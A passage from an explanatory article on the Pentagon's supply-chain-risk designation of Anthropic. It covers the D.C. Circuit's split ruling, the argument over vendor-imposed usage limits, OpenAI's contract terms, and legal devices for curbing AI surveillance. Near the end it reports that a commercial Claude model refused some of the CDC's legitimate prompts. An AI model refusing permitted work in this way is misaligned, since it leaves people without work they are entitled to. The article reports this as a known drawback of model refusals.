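The second statute gives jurisdiction to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

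The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The statute describes someone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that someone can manipulate a system without bad motives, so the Pentagon could consider "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority also accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deception and subversion, not with "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

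Henderson's reading fits the statute's purpose better, because a supplier that openly refuses a use gives its customer a chance to find another supplier, but the wording is closer to the majority's reading. The statute in the California case, which refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, is harder to apply to a contract dispute. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could make ordinary licence terms grounds for excluding a supplier.

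Both disputes were still open in late 2026. The government's appeal against Lin's provisional order was pending in October. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

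Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the surveillance limit. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Lin agreed. A vendor that refuses to sell cannot stop the government from buying from a company that sets fewer conditions.

### Should vendors set limits?

The Pentagon's position rests partly on democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say over Anthropic's usage policy, which the company could rewrite next year. The Pentagon also has a practical concern that having to call Anthropic for an exception could be dangerous during an attack. Michael testified that the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to make such calls in real time. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America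 First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

According to Zeale, Michael also argued that the Pentagon would never engage in mass surveillance of Americans because it is already illegal. Some forms are illegal, such as wiretapping the country without court orders. But "mass surveillance" is not a legal category, and other forms may be lawful. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has taken the view that it needs no warrant for location data it buys. If that is correct, a contract for all lawful uses would let the Pentagon use a model to analyze purchased records on millions of Americans.

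Amodei had made the same point to the Pentagon, writing that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This is a good argument for a new statute, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to companies. According to TechRadar, Noam Brown, a researcher at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies. But until Congress acts, a contract may contain the only written rule against a particular use of AI.

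### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, and critics objected that this left room for domestic surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms added on 2 March that rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

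The reference to bought data addresses the clearest gap in existing law. The Pentagon's willingness to accept it suggests that officials objected less to a limit on surveillance than to Anthropic's insistence on setting it. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance, so the parties could disagree about Americans whose records turn up in a search for something else. As of 3 March, the two sides had not yet formally signed the wording, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled public statements had only raised more questions about what the company would do for the government.

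Not every vendor asked for this much. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February.

### Ways to entrench limits on AI

The main legal limits proposed for AI surveillance are adapted from older surveillance law. They differ in who would have to act to remove them, and officials could get around some of them while they remain in force.

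| Device, if Congress adopted it | Who could remove it | How officials might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for analysis | Congress, by a new statute | Argue that a use of AI is not a search |
| Exclusive statutory route | Congress, by a new statute | Argue that the president has inherent power |
| Annual spending ban | Congress, by leaving it out of the next budget | Move the work to another agency |
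| Sunset on a power | Congress would have to vote to keep the power | Renew orders just before the deadline |
| Right to sue | Congress; judges could also narrow it | Keep the analysis secret |
| Independent audit | Congress, or the president if he can dismiss the auditors | Leave posts empty or withhold files |
| Compulsory logging | Congress | Keep the logs from outsiders |
| Technical restriction | Congress, if a statute requires it; otherwise the company or agency | Buy a different system |

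A warrant for analysis would require a judge's approval when an agency examines records, as well as when it collects them. For example, an officer would need a warrant before asking a model to build a profile of a named American from stored data. The Biggs amendment of 2024 would have created a similar requirement for Section 702. Searches without a suspect are harder to regulate. No judge could find probable cause against everyone whose purchases resemble a bomb-maker's, so Congress would have to forbid such searches or write special conditions for them.

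Congress could follow the 1978 model in FISA by listing the only situations in which agencies may use AI to analyse Americans' records in bulk, and making any other such use a crime. Government lawyers could then no longer treat the absence of a rule as permission. They could still argue, as John Yoo did in 2001, that no statute can restrict the president on national security.

Congress has used a spending ban against this kind of system before. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a programme to search travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003, but it let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and parts of the research moved to the NSA under other names. A ban in an annual budget law also expires with that law, so its supporters have to get it passed again every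 year.

Legislators could set an expiry date for any power to analyse records in bulk. Section 702's expiry date had little immediate effect because existing orders remained in force after it. A statute could avoid this by ending every order on the same day as the power, though legislators might then be more afraid to let the power lapse.

A right to sue would need to work for people who cannot prove that a model has examined their records. Congress could let anyone whose data is in a system sue for a fixed sum in damages without proving a financial loss. But the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if a statute gives them a claim. Congress therefore cannot simply adopt the approach in *Klass*, under which people can challenge secret surveillance because it might affect them.

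Independent auditors could sample an agency's requests to an AI model and check whether each had a lawful purpose. An auditor inside the executive branch has been easy to remove since June 2026, when the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of independent agencies. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress.

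The auditors would need logs of who used the system, what they asked, which records the model read and what it produced. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require police forces that use high-risk AI systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Storing a copy outside the agency would make it harder for officials to delete the record of an embarrassing request.

Technical restrictions apply even if nobody reads a log afterwards. An agency could encrypt its records and give a court one of the keys, or a company could train a model to refuse certain requests. But refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix.

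The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives companies a reason to avoid such restrictions, because the majority counted Claude's restrictions among the grounds for excluding Anthropic. If a statute required the same restrictions in every model the government buys, companies would not risk exclusion for including them, and agencies could not escape them by changing vendors.
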